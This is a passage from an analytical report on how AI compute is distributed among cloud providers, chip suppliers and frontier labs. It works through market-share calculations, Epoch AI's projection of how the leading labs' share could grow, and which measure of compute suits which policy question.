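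The 71% also includes a lot of compute that nobody can rent. Meta owned about 11% of the world's total and had no cloud business at the time. Google owned about 25% and kept roughly half for its own use. Taking out Meta's chips and Google's internal half leaves 76.5% of the world's compute, of which Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google's cloud had 47.5 points:

(71 − 11 − 12.5) ÷ (100 − 11 − 12.5) ≈ 62%

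This figure is closer to the four companies' share of the rental market, but it is not an exact measure because it includes chips that Amazon and Microsoft use themselves, cloud capacity that Google uses to run Gemini, and chips in China that foreign developers may be unable to rent.

For a developer that needs chips next month, free capacity matters more than total capacity. When Anthropic was short of compute in May 2026, it turned to SpaceX, which had spare chips. SpaceX is not one of the five hyperscalers, and its Colossus sites had no more than about 7% of the world's AI compute, so a study of only the biggest owners would have missed it.

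Companies that rent chips can also shut out competitors. Epoch AI notes that long-term contracts already cover much of the cloud market, and that the top labs may buy out capacity that others are using. It thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause of this year's rise of about 30% in GPU rental prices. These two companies own almost no chips, but their demand may have priced out universities and start-ups.

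Chip suppliers may have the most power to deny developers access to compute. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design at over 90%, so a developer that changed cloud companies would usually still have depended on Nvidia. That dependence has since weakened. Google's TPUs alone made up nearly a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. However, TSMC makes most advanced chips, whichever company designs them.

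A high ownership share is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether anyone has excluded a rival. To establish that, a competition authority would need to know how much capacity is free, how long existing contracts last, what it costs to switch and whether any supplier has refused a customer. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff looked at such terms in their 2025 report on cloud partnerships.

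### Forecasts of which lab will lead

Some forecasters use compute to predict which AI company will lead. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, comes with a forecast of this kind. It projects the world's stock of AI chips, then the leading company's share, then how that company will divide its share between research, training and running its models. The same chain for OpenAI at the end of 2025, using Epoch AI's estimates and assuming that its final training runs took about the same share of research spending as in 2024, looks like this:

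16 million H100e in operation × 11% used by OpenAI × 50% for research × 10% for final training runs ≈ 88,000 H100e

An error in any of the four numbers changes the result proportionally. The split between research and inference can also reverse the ranking of two companies. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e and used roughly half, 870,000, for research. Anthropic had about 1.19 million. If it had used 75% for research, it would have had 890,000, slightly more than OpenAI, despite having a third less compute overall.

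#### How a 20% share could double

In its May newsletter, Epoch AI gave what it called a "naïve illustration" of how fast the top labs' share could grow. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute. Their compute quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did through 2025, while the world's triples. Each year their share is then multiplied by 4 ÷ 3, or 1.33, which is what Epoch AI means by growing 33% faster:

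share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ ln(4 ÷ 3), or 2.4 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 2.5. Two doublings take the share to 80% in just under five years. The table starts from the 16 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates were running at the end of 2025:

| Years from the start | World total, millions of H100e | The two labs, millions of H100e | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
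| 0 | 16 | 3.2 | 20% |
| 1 | 48 | 13 | 27% |
| 2 | 144 | 51 | 36% |
| 3 | 432 | 205 | 47% |
| 4 | 1,296 | 819 | 63% |
| 5 | 3,888 | 3,277 | 84% |
| 6 | 11,664 | 13,107 | 112% |

The last row is impossible, so at least one of the growth rates has to change within six years. The totals become implausible sooner. At the efficiency of OpenAI's 2025 fleet, the fifth year's 3.9 billion H100e would need about 4,200 gigawatts, or more than 800 sites of the size Meta's Hyperion might eventually reach. Even if chips became ten times as efficient, they would need more than 80 such sites.

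The result is also sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. If the labs grew 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, their share would take 4.5 years to double. If they started at 15%, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate, they would reach 80% after 5.8 years instead of 4.8. But if all five leading developers, which together have about 38%, grew fourfold a year, they would take up the world's entire supply in less than three and a half years.

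Some evidence suggests the gap in growth rates will last through 2026 and perhaps 2027. Epoch AI cites an internal OpenAI forecast of a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If OpenAI's power capacity grows from 1.9 gigawatts to 12 by the end of that year, it will have grown about 2.5-fold a year, and its computing power will have grown faster still. Hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year, which suggests the world's compute will roughly triple again in 2026.

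Epoch AI's main conclusion is that once the labs run out of other companies' compute to take over, their own compute can grow only as fast as the world's. To keep quadrupling the labs' compute, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

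None of this shows which lab will lead, since the 20% is the combined share of two competitors. It is also a share of compute used, not owned, and a forecast based on ownership could have been badly wrong this year. At the end of 2025, Anthropic used about 1.9 times as much compute as SpaceXAI. Moving Colossus 1's 276,000 H100e from SpaceXAI to Anthropic, with everything else unchanged, would have raised that ratio to 4.3 without changing which chips SpaceX owned.

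### Which measure fits which question

| Policy question | Measure it needs | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses money if chips fall in value? | Owned | Leases, guarantees and loans secured on the chips |
| Which company could a government order to keep records or shut out a customer? | Operated | The operator's home country and the site's location |
| How much compute can Chinese developers use? | Owned and rented | Smuggled chips, and how well Huawei's chips work in practice |
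| Could a cloud company hold back a competitor? | Rented | Notice periods, exclusive terms and free capacity elsewhere |
| Which lab has the most compute for developing its next model? | Allocated to the frontier lab | The split between research and inference |
| Does a model exceed a legal threshold? | Used in one training run | Any later fine-tuning that the law also counts |
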